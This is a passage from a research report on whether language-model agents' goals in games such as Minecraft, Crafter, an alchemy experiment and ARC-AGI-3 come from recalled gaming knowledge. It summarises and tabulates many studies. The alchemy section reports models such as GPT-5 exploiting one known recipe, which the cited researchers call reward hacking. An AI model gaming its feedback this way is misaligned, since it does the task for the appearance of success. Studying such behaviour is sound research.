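|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software corrects ingredients and actions | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
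| Model corrects ingredients, software corrects actions | 57 | 30 | 57 | 29 |
| Nobody corrects ingredients, software corrects actions | 53 | 13 | 53 | 13 |
| Software corrects ingredients, model corrects actions | 93 | 93 | 12 | 12 |
| Nobody corrects either | 46 | 13 | 19 | 11 |

When the ingredients had changed, the model's corrections to them helped, but were far worse than the software's. Its corrections to the actions worked well under the normal rules but failed almost completely under altered ones, presumably because the model had already partly learned the right actions for the normal rules. A larger model might have done better, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which resembles GPT-4's behaviour in Mars.

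XENON changes its methods a great deal but never changes its goals. The researchers supplied the names of the 67 items. At each point, software picks one that the agent has not yet obtained but appears to have the ingredients for, favouring those with the fewest failed revisions and the simplest recipes. The software therefore seeks novelty only in items. In a separate version of the game with graphics, the model could propose its own temporary goal, such as getting out of the water, when the character was stuck.

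*WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses another method to correct a model from outside. Its agent uses a language model to predict whether an action will succeed, then compares the prediction with what happens. The model also writes rules based on the agent's experience, for example that an action fails without the proper tool, and turns them into short programs. The software discards rules that make wrong predictions and keeps a small set that corrects as many of the model's errors as possible. When a rule contradicts the model's prediction, the agent follows the rule.

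They tested WALL-E on Minecraft's ordinary tech tree, whose rules had not been changed to contradict what the model had learned. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested its successor, *WALL-E 2.0*, in the Mars worlds, where the rules did contradict it. The successor earned 6.4 points with altered task dependencies, more than any of Tang and colleagues' language model agents, and its rules eventually corrected 92 percent of a set of the model's wrong predictions. Unlike a program that overrides the model, Induction from Reflection gives it rules in ordinary language, which it can ignore when they conflict with what it has learned.

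Both versions of WALL-E work on benchmark tasks, such as obtaining a diamond or unlocking Crafter's achievements. When a rule blocks a plan, the agent looks for another way to complete the task. It doesn't reconsider whether the task is worth doing, and the researchers had no reason to want it to.

With all three kinds of change in place, even WALL-E 2.0 earned only 1.3 points. Poor results in an altered world can have many causes. An agent may keep using old recipes, fail to explore enough in the time available, or die before it has learned anything, and only the first of these is evidence about recall.

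### Goals that come from recipes

A remembered recipe supplies a series of smaller goals as well as a method. Someone who wants a table and believes that tables are made of wood will look for wood. In one of the Mars worlds, a GPT-4 agent kept searching for a tree although it could have mined nearby stone without tools. Wood was on its list of achievements, but GPT-4 must have learned the connection between wood and trees before the game. The agent's goal of finding a tree to get wood therefore came at least partly from memory.

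Voyager's curriculum asks for one short task at a time, so many of its tasks, such as making planks, could be intermediate goals that serve a later one. If GPT-4's goal was an iron pickaxe, its knowledge of the recipe would account for the logs, planks, sticks and stone tools that came first. The altered-rules tests provide reasonably good evidence that these intermediate goals come from recall, because they show how strongly remembered recipes guide a model's plans and how long they can keep doing so after they stop working in the game.

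A model's beliefs about recipes can also stop it from considering a goal, as happened with mining diamonds by hand in Mars. In Voyager, GPT-4 also had to judge partly from memory which tasks were too hard. A model that is wrong about what is possible will therefore make some odd choices, regardless of its preferences.

We still don't know why GPT-4 would choose an iron pickaxe as its final goal, because the tests either supplied the goals or left the model's proposals out of the results. These experiments also used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may correct their recipes much sooner. That would make them better at altered games, but it wouldn't show where their goals come from. For example, a model could immediately learn that wood comes from grass and still use it to make the pickaxe that a Minecraft guide recommends.

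## Tests that add game knowledge or compare models that differ in it

Altering a game's rules makes a model's knowledge of it wrong. Researchers can also keep the rules and change how much the model knows, either by giving it a wiki or manual or by swapping it for a model that has learned more or less about the game. If a model's goals come from gaming knowledge, they should change when that knowledge does. Most of these experiments recorded how far the model got rather than what it tried to do, so the evidence about goals comes mostly from details reported alongside the main results.

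### Voyager's wiki lookup

A wiki-grounded planner is an agent whose model receives a game's wiki, manual or recipe list while it plans. Voyager could work this way. GPT-3.5 wrote questions about Minecraft and named the concept each one was about, such as "wooden pickaxe". The software could then find the most relevant page in MineDojo's copy of the wiki, and GPT-3.5 would answer using that page and its own knowledge. GPT-4 received the question and the answer, but not the page.

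The wiki can't explain Voyager's early goals, because GPT-4 received the wiki-based answers only after the agent had completed 15 tasks. The wiki could have affected later goals, though. One of the sample questions for GPT-3.5 was which tasks to do after crafting a wooden pickaxe, so the answers could include players' usual advice.

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced six parts of Voyager to find out how much each contributed, but the wiki was not one of them. They expected the wiki to be more useful in a game that GPT-3.5 had not learned about.

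### Giving GPT-4 a paper about Crafter

In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) turned Hafner's paper on Crafter into a manual. Their software asked a language model whether each paragraph of the paper would help a player. The model then read the useful paragraphs and extracted general advice, the objects to use or avoid, and the game's objectives and available actions with their requirements. The software combined the answers into a summary.

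At every step of the game, GPT-4 received this summary and a text description of the last two screens. It then answered nine questions. In one it listed the three most important sub-tasks, and in the last it chose the best action, which the software carried out. GPT-4 received no reward and no examples of play. It chose its own sub-tasks, but the summary already listed the game's objectives, so it was only partly free to choose.

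The table shows the results when Wu and colleagues withheld parts of the summary. Each figure for GPT-4 comes from five trials. Crafter's tech tree has seven levels.

| What GPT-4 received | Average reward | Deepest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| The full summary | 12.3 | 6 |
| The summary without one requirement for the wooden pickaxe | 9.4 | 4 |
| Only the actions and their requirements | 8.2 | 4 |
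| No summary | 0.5 | 1 |
| (Random actions, without GPT-4) | 2.1 | 1 |

GPT-4 did slightly better with the full summary than DreamerV3, which earned 11.7 after a million steps of training. GPT-4 did no better without the summary than an agent acting at random. Wu and colleagues expected this because they considered Crafter new to GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, the month Hafner's paper appeared.

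This result is still surprising if models recall their goals from Minecraft, as is Codex's failure to suggest a wooden pickaxe in Crafter. But GPT-4 may have had sensible goals that it couldn't carry out. The summary listed the actions, and without it GPT-4 may not have had their names. The software searched GPT-4's answer for one of 17 action names and performed a default action if it found none.

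The test with only the actions and their requirements is more informative about goals. Without the list of objectives or any advice about playing well, GPT-4 still earned two thirds of the full reward and reached the fourth level. It evidently didn't need to read that tools were worth making. It may have known this from Minecraft or noticed that collecting stone required a pickaxe. The list of actions was also a clue, since six of the 17 make a tool.

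In the version with one requirement missing, the researchers deleted the lines saying that a wooden pickaxe requires a crafting table. Eleven later achievements depend on that pickaxe. GPT-4 tried to make one without a table and failed, then tried to make a wooden sword instead. After more failures, it worked out that it needed a table, returned to its original goal and made the pickaxe. Wu and colleagues describe the discovery as guessing and trying, though GPT-4 could also have remembered that Minecraft players need a crafting table.

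*SmartPlay* (2023), a collection of games for testing language models, reuses the full summary as a manual and points out that it too omits some quantities, including the eight stones needed for a furnace. A Minecraft furnace also takes eight, so a model could have filled this gap from memory.

One omission from Hafner's paper seems to have directly affected the agent's goals. Even with the full summary, GPT-4 never placed a stone on the ground, although this is one of Crafter's 22 achievements and agents that act at random often manage it. Wu and colleagues think this is because the paper doesn't describe placing stones as beneficial. If they are right, GPT-4 relied on the paper to decide what was worth doing. Minecraft players place blocks all the time, so a model that copied their habits would probably have placed a stone. A model seeking novelty would probably have tried it too, but the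 questions didn't ask GPT-4 to seek novelty. But this is only one missing action, and there could be other reasons for it.

### Fifteen goals from one game

Few experiments report the goals a model proposed, but Wu and colleagues also publish GPT-4's answers from the start of one game. In the first five steps, as the character walked towards a tree with a cow nearby, GPT-4 named these sub-tasks in order of priority.

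| Step | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chop down the tree for wood | Kill the cow for food | Explore |
| 2 | Collect wood | Kill the cow for meat | Use grass to clear a path or build a shelter |
| 3 | Collect wood | Craft a wooden pickaxe and sword | Collect food and water |
| 4 | Collect wood | Craft a wooden pickaxe | Get meat from the cow |
| 5 | Collect wood | Craft a wooden pickaxe | Kill the cow for food and leather |

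Thirteen of the fifteen are acquisitive. The exceptions are exploring and the path or shelter.

GPT-4 added that leather could be used to make armour, but Crafter has neither leather nor armour. Minecraft has both, and its cows drop leather. GPT-4 also wrote that an axe would speed up collecting wood, which is true in Minecraft, but Crafter has no axes. GPT-4 might have drawn on general knowledge that leather comes from cows and axes cut wood. But together the two mistakes look like advice for Minecraft, even though GPT-4's prompt included Crafter's list of actions.

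Wang and colleagues may have banned shelters in Voyager because GPT-4 kept proposing them. GPT-4's mention of a shelter fits that explanation, but the model could also have got the idea from Hafner's paper.

These are only five steps from one game, and most of the goals repeat. The questions also encouraged GPT-4 to think about resources, because the first one asked it to list the objects in view and what resource each provided. A model that has just described a cow as a source of food is likely to suggest killing it to eat. A question about what each object was doing might have led to other goals.

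### Planners with a fixed target

Other wiki-grounded planners don't choose their final goals. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that must obtain an item it is given by name. Software looks the item up in the Minecraft wiki and a list of recipes. GPT-3.5 then fills in a form with the item, the quantity, the materials, the tool required and any useful information. Its instructions are to use the supplied text rather than rely purely on its own knowledge.

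Each material and tool then becomes a new goal with its own form. For example, a wooden pickaxe requires planks, sticks and a crafting table, and planks require logs. This continues until the agent reaches things it can gather without materials or tools. Another component plans the actions for each goal, starting with the logs.

The agent obtained all 262 items on the researchers' list, while earlier agents together had obtained only 78. The list left out items that players can get only by trading with villagers, opening treasure chests or finding special structures. Although the agent's actions included exploring and building from a blueprint, all its goals were to obtain something, because the form for goals allowed nothing else.

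Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of the wiki and recipes by adding components to the agent one at a time. Each version played 40 ten-minute games, always with a diamond as its target. The table shows the percentage of games in which each version obtained each item.

| Version of the agent | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 57.5 | 32.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
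| Adds division into smaller goals | 90 | 90 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Adds feedback from the game | 97.5 | 95 | 77.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Adds the wiki and recipes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 57.5 | 35 |
| Adds a memory of successful plans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 67.5 |

The wiki and recipes nearly tripled the agent's success rate for the iron pickaxe and raised its rate for diamonds sevenfold. They added little for the crafting table and wooden pickaxe, which the agent already got in nearly every game without them. Part of the benefit came from practical advice, such as how deep to dig for diamonds.

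The agent had the same target throughout, so the extra items reflect better knowledge of how to reach a diamond rather than a goal of acquiring more. The memory of successful plans raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by another 37.5 percentage points, as much as the wiki and recipes had.

The agent took its intermediate goals, however, directly from the written recipes. Wang and colleagues criticize some earlier planners, including DECKARD, for breaking down a given task according to Minecraft's recipes, which they say limits exploration. Voyager was meant to avoid this by choosing its own tasks, but the altered-rules tests suggest that remembered recipes still guided many of those choices.

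### Models that know more recipes

Yu and Lu changed models' knowledge through fine-tuning, or further training, rather than changing the text in the prompt. They wrote a quiz of 754 questions asking which materials a player needs to craft an item in Minecraft. The GPT models did much better than open models such as Meta's Llama 2, but fine-tuning on the game's recipes improved the open models' scores.

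The quiz is an imperfect measure of knowledge because the model saw three examples with answers before each question. In the sample that Yu and Lu publish, one example lists a birch boat and a chest as the materials for a birch boat with a chest, and the question asks about an acacia boat with a chest. A model that had never read about Minecraft could answer correctly by replacing "birch" with "acacia". The quiz also doesn't account for quantities.

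Yu and Lu then gave each model GPT-4's role in ADAM, which is to use records of an action's results to guess what the action requires. ADAM's checks could remove an unnecessary item from a guess but not add a missing one, so the model had to include everything the action needed. The table shows how many of the 35 problems each model solved.

| Model | Normal recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
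| GPT-4-turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama-2-70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama-2-70B, fine-tuned on recipes | 27 | 15 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on recipes | 5 | 0 |

The two versions of Llama-2-70B are the most useful comparison here because they differ only in the extra training, which taught one of them more recipes. That version solved four more problems than the other when the recipes it had learned were correct. When the recipes had changed, the extra training didn't help, and that version solved one fewer problem, which is too small a difference to mean much.

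However, strong knowledge didn't make a model inflexible. The GPT-4 models had far better knowledge of the ordinary recipes than Llama, yet they solved every problem under the altered ones. They could evidently reason from the records even when the records contradicted what they had learned. The small Llama model had also been trained on the recipes but solved almost nothing. Yu and Lu conclude that ADAM depends mainly on its model's reasoning rather than prior knowledge.

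GPT-4-turbo got a perfect score with ADAM, but Voyager used the same model and did badly in the altered game. ADAM's software gave the model a record of what had changed and a direct question about it. With Voyager's software, GPT-4 had to detect the changes while writing programs, and it received error messages that could contain the old recipes. How much a model relies on memory therefore depends heavily on how the software presents the evidence.

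The same could be true of goals. A model that usually pursues better tools might stop if its prompt listed what each earlier upgrade had made possible. But the 35 problems tested only whether a model could work out how to get an item, not whether it would have chosen to pursue one.

### Why comparing stronger and weaker models doesn't help much

An agent may collect more with a stronger model for reasons other than gaming knowledge. Wang and colleagues compared Voyager's results using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 only wrote the programs. GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged whether the agent had completed them, so the experiment doesn't show what goals GPT-3.5 would have set.

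GPT-4 may still have chosen different tasks in the two versions. Weaker programs fail more often, so GPT-4 would have seen a longer list of failed tasks, and it was instructed to avoid anything too hard. An agent's goals can therefore change because it becomes less skilled, even though the same model chooses them.

Wu and colleagues gave several models the same summary of Crafter and a simpler prompt with two questions. GPT-4 earned an average of 7.3, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, earned 4.5. Anthropic's Claude and the open model Alpaca-30b both earned 0.1 and Google's Bard earned −0.9, all worse than random actions. The differences could reflect what the models already knew about such games, but also how well they followed instructions or kept track of the situation.

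The way the software asks for an action matters just as much. GPT-4 had the full summary both times, but its reward fell from 12.3 to 2.4 when it answered only the final question about the best action instead of all nine questions. GPT-3.5-turbo earned 3.3 with all nine questions and the full summary, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to its difficulty following detailed instructions.

*AgentKit* (2024), which presents another way of organising a model's reasoning, reports that GPT-4-turbo earned less than the older GPT-4 when both used SPRING's method. It suggests that GPT-4-turbo's more consistent answers made it more likely to get stuck, and that it was worse at spatial reasoning. With AgentKit's own method, GPT-4-turbo earned 80 percent more than it had with SPRING's. The two models could have produced these results even if they knew the same things about games.

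All of these models date from early 2024 or before, and current ones would probably do much better. Comparing current models could therefore tell us even less about recall. If they all know Minecraft's recipes thoroughly, differences in their goals must come from something else, such as how their developers trained them to follow instructions.

### A cleaner comparison

A better experiment would start with one model and make copies that differ only in what they have read about the game. Yu and Lu's fine-tuned Llama shows that this is possible, but recipes are only part of game-progression knowledge. A model can learn from them how to make an iron pickaxe without learning that players usually want one.

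Researchers could therefore train four copies on equal amounts of different text. One would train on recipes, one on players' advice about what to do next, and one on building tutorials. The fourth would train on text unrelated to games, to check whether extra training changes a model's goals regardless of subject. Baker and colleagues similarly trained their imitation agent on different collections of videos, but it learned skills and habits from the same footage, and the two are easier to separate in text.

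All four copies would then get the same prompt in the same world. The prompt would not contain a sample task, a ban on building or advice about better equipment. The researchers would also give each copy one quiz about recipes and another about what players usually do next. They should keep these quizzes in separate conversations from the game, since a model that has just answered hundreds of questions about crafting might be more inclined to propose it.

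To keep skill from affecting the goals, each copy would first propose goals for the same saved situations without carrying them out. The character might be in a forest with three logs, for example, or outside a village in full iron armour. The copies could then play the game through a shared controller that carried out all kinds of goals equally well. This second stage is necessary because goals may change over a long period of play.

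The software would record every proposed goal, including those that failed or that it couldn't carry out. People who didn't know which copy had proposed a goal would decide whether it was acquisitive and record what it was for.

If one copy proposes acquisitive goals 50 percent of the time and another 60 percent, the experiment would need about 390 independent proposals from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A Voyager run of 160 iterations yields at most 160 tasks, and fewer if any task needs a second attempt. Those tasks also aren't independent, because each one depends on what the agent has already done. The saved situations would make it much easier to get enough data.

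If the copy that had read players' advice proposed many more upgrades than the one that had read recipes, that would be good evidence that models recall goals as well as methods. The evidence would be stronger if the copy trained on building tutorials also proposed more bridges and houses. If recipes alone increased acquisitive goals, the result would be harder to interpret, because the recipes might remind the model of what players do, but they would also show a model that seeks novelty which items lead to new things.

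If all four copies proposed much the same goals, the prompt or the structure of the world would become a more likely explanation. But the original model might have read so much about Minecraft that a little more made no difference. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a game and writing the players' advice themselves. One copy would read a forum where players mostly discussed getting better tools, and another would read one where they mostly discussed visiting distant places. Both forums would contain the same recipes and describe the same world, so the copies would differ only in what they had read about players' goals.

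## What models pursue in worlds they have not read about

Researchers can train a model on an invented game, but they can also give an existing model a game that nobody has written about and record what it tries to do. It matters which parts of the game are new. Minecraft generates new terrain for every world but keeps the same items and recipes, so a model that learned the recipes from a wiki can still use them all on a map that no player has ever seen.

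### Voyager in a new world

Wang and colleagues gave Voyager four tasks in a new world and described them as unseen, but GPT-4's training data very likely included text about all four items, including the diamond pickaxe and the compass.

The full Voyager never failed. Without its stored programs, it succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but took roughly one and a half times as many iterations. GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft evidently remained useful on the new map, but it was not sufficient, because AutoGPT also relied on GPT-4 and never succeeded within the limit of 50 iterations. When the researchers gave AutoGPT Voyager's stored programs, it succeeded in four of 12 attempts.

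The test shows that Voyager's skills carry over to new terrain, but not what GPT-4 would pursue without game knowledge, because GPT-4 still had it. Even in the main runs, where GPT-4 chose the goals, differences in terrain affected only minor discoveries.

When recipes are altered, less of what a model has learned about the game applies. But a pickaxe with a new recipe still has its old name, which the model may associate with something players want. A stricter test would change the names too.

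### Six potions with hidden recipes

The alchemy game that Molinaro and colleagues used is closer to a world that no model has read about, because its recipes are arbitrary and differ between ten versions of the game. The player chooses from four ingredients, such as mushrooms, a butterfly, a horseshoe and a frog. An easy potion uses two ingredients and has 12 possible recipes, while a hard one uses four and has 24. A blind guess is right about 8 percent of the time for an easy potion and 4 percent for a hard one.

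The player can choose any of the six potions from the start. The game is a little like a tech tree, in that some recipes contain parts of others and some potions take other potions as ingredients, but it supplies those ingredients ready-made. The player therefore carries forward knowledge of the recipes but no potions.

The models played in text, with the rules and a record of every earlier turn in the prompt. On each free turn, the prompt contained the question of which potion the model would like to create, but no instruction to explore, learn all the recipes or brew as many potions as possible. The table shows the averages for the 175 people and for 50 runs of each model.

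| Player | Chose an easy potion | Repeated the previous potion | Brewed the chosen potion correctly | Correct on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 63% | 35% | 26% | 17% |

(Centaur is a model that its developers trained further on data from psychology experiments.)

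People chose easy potions 61 percent of the time. This doesn't suggest that they preferred easy goals, because four of the six potions are easy in the version of the game that Molinaro and colleagues print, so random choices would be easy 67 percent of the time. People did persist with a potion, repeating their previous choice more often than the 17 percent expected by chance. Once they had learned the recipes, they tended to rehearse them in cycles.

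GPT-5 and Qwen mostly found one recipe and kept using it. In the median GPT-5 run, the model chose only easy potions and scored about one in six on the surprise test, as would a player who knew a single recipe. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model exploited a known solution to get positive feedback, which here was only a message that the flask had filled.

Claude's average share of easy potions is similar to the human share, but it hides large differences between runs. A typical run consisted almost entirely of easy potions or almost entirely of hard ones, probably depending on which kind was listed first. In all 50 runs, Claude chose the first potion on the list most often, and in most runs it never found a working recipe. The order of the menu, which is part of the interface, seems to have determined Claude's goal almost by itself.

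Gemini came closest to people in what it chose and how often it repeated itself, and it learned nearly every recipe. But its scores varied much less from run to run than people's did from person to person.

These patterns don't seem to come from playing in text. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, played a reconstruction of the human version through a web browser. It chose the same potion as on the previous turn 84 percent of the time, and it often repeated the same ingredients whether or not they had worked.

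### Human habits and invented names

If models had learned from human writing to choose goals as people do, most of them should have resembled people more closely than they did. Even Centaur, which was further trained on records of people's choices in experiments, switched potions far more often than people did. When Molinaro and colleagues instructed models to respond like typical student participants, GPT-5 hardly changed, and Gemini began to repeat potions less often than people did.

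This is evidence against a broad version of the recall explanation, in which a model learns how people choose goals and applies that anywhere. It is only weak evidence against a narrower version, in which the model repeats advice about a specific game. People have written a lot about what to do after making a stone pickaxe, but almost nothing about which of six potions to brew in a psychology experiment.

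Molinaro and colleagues also replaced the important words with invented ones. Potions became "daxes", ingredients became "blickets", and each potion had a name such as "wub" or "gorp". The models kept the same habits. GPT-5 repeated its previous choice 99 percent of the time, Claude 94 percent, Qwen 87 percent, Gemini 49 percent and Centaur 41 percent. Claude still chose the first item on the list most often in every run.

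Another version kept the structure of the game but replaced the potions with acrobatic moves made up of actions such as "arch" and "tuck". Claude succeeded on 45 percent of its turns, up from 7 percent, but still repeated its previous choice 96 percent of the time. Familiar words could evidently affect how well a model pursued a goal without much changing how it chose one.

The habits therefore don't depend on the words "potion" and "ingredient". But those words gave the models little guidance about goals, since nothing in ordinary writing suggests that a green potion is more worth having than a pink one. An iron pickaxe is known to be valuable, so replacing its name with "wub" would remove much more guidance. Names also mattered more to people who played Little Alchemy 2, because they hinted at which combinations would work. Nobody tested people on the invented-word version of the alchemy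 game, so the models' results on it are compared with those of people who played the original.

Every goal available to choose was to make something, so all of them count as acquisitive in this report's sense, and the experiment can't show whether a model prefers such goals to others. Neither the game nor the prompt rewarded accumulating potions. GPT-5 didn't try to make a full set, though Gemini could have done so easily. When it wasn't told to seek novelty, GPT-5 brewed the same thing again and again.

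A second game did involve accumulation. The player had 300 rounds to fill fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish, but each net could hold only one kind, and switching to another meant losing everything in the net. The offers changed over time, so it was sometimes better to give up a half-full net. People tended to persist too long. GPT-5 persisted even longer. In 30 of its 40 runs, Claude never switched animals, and in each of the other ten it switched only once. The models' instructions were to score as many points as possible, so filling nets was an assigned goal, and the models could choose only what to fill them with.

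### A tech tree with invented names

A fuller test would combine invented names with items that accumulate and unlock one another. A program could generate hundreds of small worlds, each with 60 things to discover, most of them available only after the player has found certain others. Every name would be meaningless, so a model could not recall how to make an item or how highly players regard it.

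Even if every name were invented, a model could still recognise a crafting game from its structure and vocabulary, so the program should decide at random whether to present each discovery as an item to make, a place to reach or a person to meet. Making a wub might open the way to a place called Fep in one world, while in another, a person the player has to meet might take the wub's place in the tree. On average, items would then unlock no more than places and people do.

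If a third of the available options were items, a model that chose only for novelty would pick items about a third of the time. A model that picked them half the time would be responding to something else, and the prompt's wording could help identify it. If the preference appeared with words such as "craft" and "upgrade" but disappeared when the same options had neutral descriptions, that would suggest that the vocabulary of crafting games leads the model to choose as players of those games do. The program should also shuffle the order of the options, given how Claude chose its potions.

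### Working out the aim of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which creates tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided similarities to existing games and excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

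The paper lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test, and defines it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. But every level has a fixed win condition, so a player has to work out the designers' goal rather than choose one. The games are still useful for this question because a model has to guess the goal before it has much evidence, and its guesses may show what goals it assumes games usually have.

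*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in May 2026, examines 160 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 percent. It reports that the models repeatedly mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. They formed a theory of the whole game from a partial visual resemblance, then used their moves to test it.

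GPT-5.5, for instance, mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning about "bricks at the top and a paddle". Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, describes the same problem in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, using Battleships and Pac-Man as examples.

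Mistaking an unfamiliar game for a known one is better evidence that models recall goals than the altered-recipe tests, which mostly showed recall of methods. A model that thinks it is playing Breakout has the wrong goal in mind, and it can't have learned that goal from the game in front of it. However, the recalled goals often don't involve collecting anything. Frogger is about crossing a road and a river, Sokoban about pushing boxes into place, and Tetris about clearing rows. ARC Prize's list also includes Boulder Dash, in which the player collects diamonds, but the analysis doesn't count how many of the mistaken goals involved collecting. The games being tested reward only finishing levels.

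If the same thing happens in Minecraft, GPT-4 proposes pickaxes as goals because players pursue them, and it would propose something else in a game that resembled Frogger. Its goals would come from gaming knowledge rather than a general preference for acquiring things.

The ARC Prize analysis has limitations. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysts used a separate mode that encouraged it to describe its interpretation of the game. Language models did the first round of analysis, and a person then checked the findings. A model may also mention Tetris just as a convenient way to describe falling shapes. In one game, GPT-5.5 kept switching between Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, which looks more like a search for a description than a firm belief about the goal.

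Gaming knowledge can also help. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, argues that a model brings strong expectations from video games about what counts as progress and what the goal is likely to be. The model can solve a game in a few hundred moves if those expectations are right, but otherwise each further action reinforces the mistake.

The way a game looks may influence which goals a model recalls. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, includes five ARC-AGI-3 games rewritten as short strings of characters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules, although the best AI systems had scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March. A string of characters presumably looks less like Breakout than a coloured grid does. But the rewritten games were not exact copies and required less spatial reasoning,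 which could explain the difference even if the models' assumptions about goals stayed the same.

A model can also use the game to test its guesses about the goal. *Twin* (2026) presents an agent that builds a working copy of the game and writes several competing descriptions of what might count as winning. The model's existing knowledge may suggest these descriptions, but the agent tests them in the game. It plans a route to a state that fits one of them. If the level ends there, the agent has support for that description, and if the level continues, the agent discards it.

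Newer models are much better at this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and nearly 100 percent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra kept compact notes on each game's rules in its own shorthand. The report doesn't say whether Astra still began by comparing the games to familiar ones, but any such comparisons evidently did little harm.

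This progress may not carry over to Minecraft. A wrong guess about the goal in ARC-AGI-3 eventually fails, because the level doesn't end. But an agent that treats Minecraft as a race to diamond tools will get them if it is skilled enough, and nothing in the game will indicate that it could have pursued something else. Models that are excellent at discovering hidden goals could still rely on recalled ones when a game has no hidden goal.

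### Tasks that an agent sets itself outside games

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tested an agent outside a game. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the ability to run code and to list, read and write files in the folder that contained its software. In each run, the agent proposed a task, tried to complete it and could save a summary for later runs. A person could suggest tasks or comment on them, but the agent also ran many times without human input.

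When the agent ran alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. It also wrote programs to check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several to check for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the model's training data, in which such tasks are common.

These are standard exercises for people learning to program, much as a wooden pickaxe is a standard first project in Minecraft. The parallel supports the recall explanation, though nobody measured how often the exercises occurred in the training data. Another explanation is that the agent acted by writing code, so a small program was the easiest thing for it to make.

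The agent often proposed the same task twice, sometimes because it hadn't recorded finishing it. At other times it saved the result but not the task. Its tasks were most varied when the instructions encouraged it to record each task with its actions and their outcome. An agent needs a record of what it has done to avoid repeating itself, and Voyager's software kept one automatically.

The agent explored its files only when the system prompt encouraged it to be curious and look around. Even then, it often got stuck reading the same files repeatedly. If a person asked for more novel tasks, the next ones were more novel, but the agent didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

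Nachkov and colleagues list no tasks whose goal was to gather resources or obtain better tools. The agent did make a password generator, which could strictly count as crafting, but not as a step toward anything else. It never had to write a particular program to gain access to something in the folder, and the prompt rewarded exploring and keeping records rather than accumulating things. The observations are informal, with no counts, and come from one small model that others have long surpassed.

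### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Szeider gave six larger models even less direction, telling them only that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, which became its input for the next. It could also store information in a memory and message a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

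Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three kinds of behaviour.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 set out to build a "rich knowledge base" and began with ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have copied this method to search for short paths. o3 proposed adding a repellent scent for bad routes and worked out some of the mathematics. It then wrote a program to test the idea, although it could not run the code, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs.

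All six models received the same prompt and tools, so these can't explain why GPT-5 always chose projects and Opus always chose philosophy. The difference must come mostly from the models, including how their developers trained them after pretraining. Three identical results out of three are weaker evidence than they might seem, because Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which leave little room for variation. He also doesn't report that anyone else independently classified the runs.

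The prompt probably still influenced what the models had in common. It described an agent that was designed for continuous exploration, existed in cycles, and had to originate all activity itself. For an agent with those instructions and no surroundings except its own notes, the obvious subject to explore is itself. The operator's replies could also steer a run. When Gemini asked about its purpose in one run, the operator replied that the aim was to observe what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it.

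The closest the agents came to trying to acquire things was collecting information, as o3 did in its knowledge base. Opus ended its runs with an average of 32 entries in memory and Grok with six. The prompt stated that the agents' memories would persist, which may have encouraged them to store things, but neither the prompt nor the setting rewarded them for having more entries.

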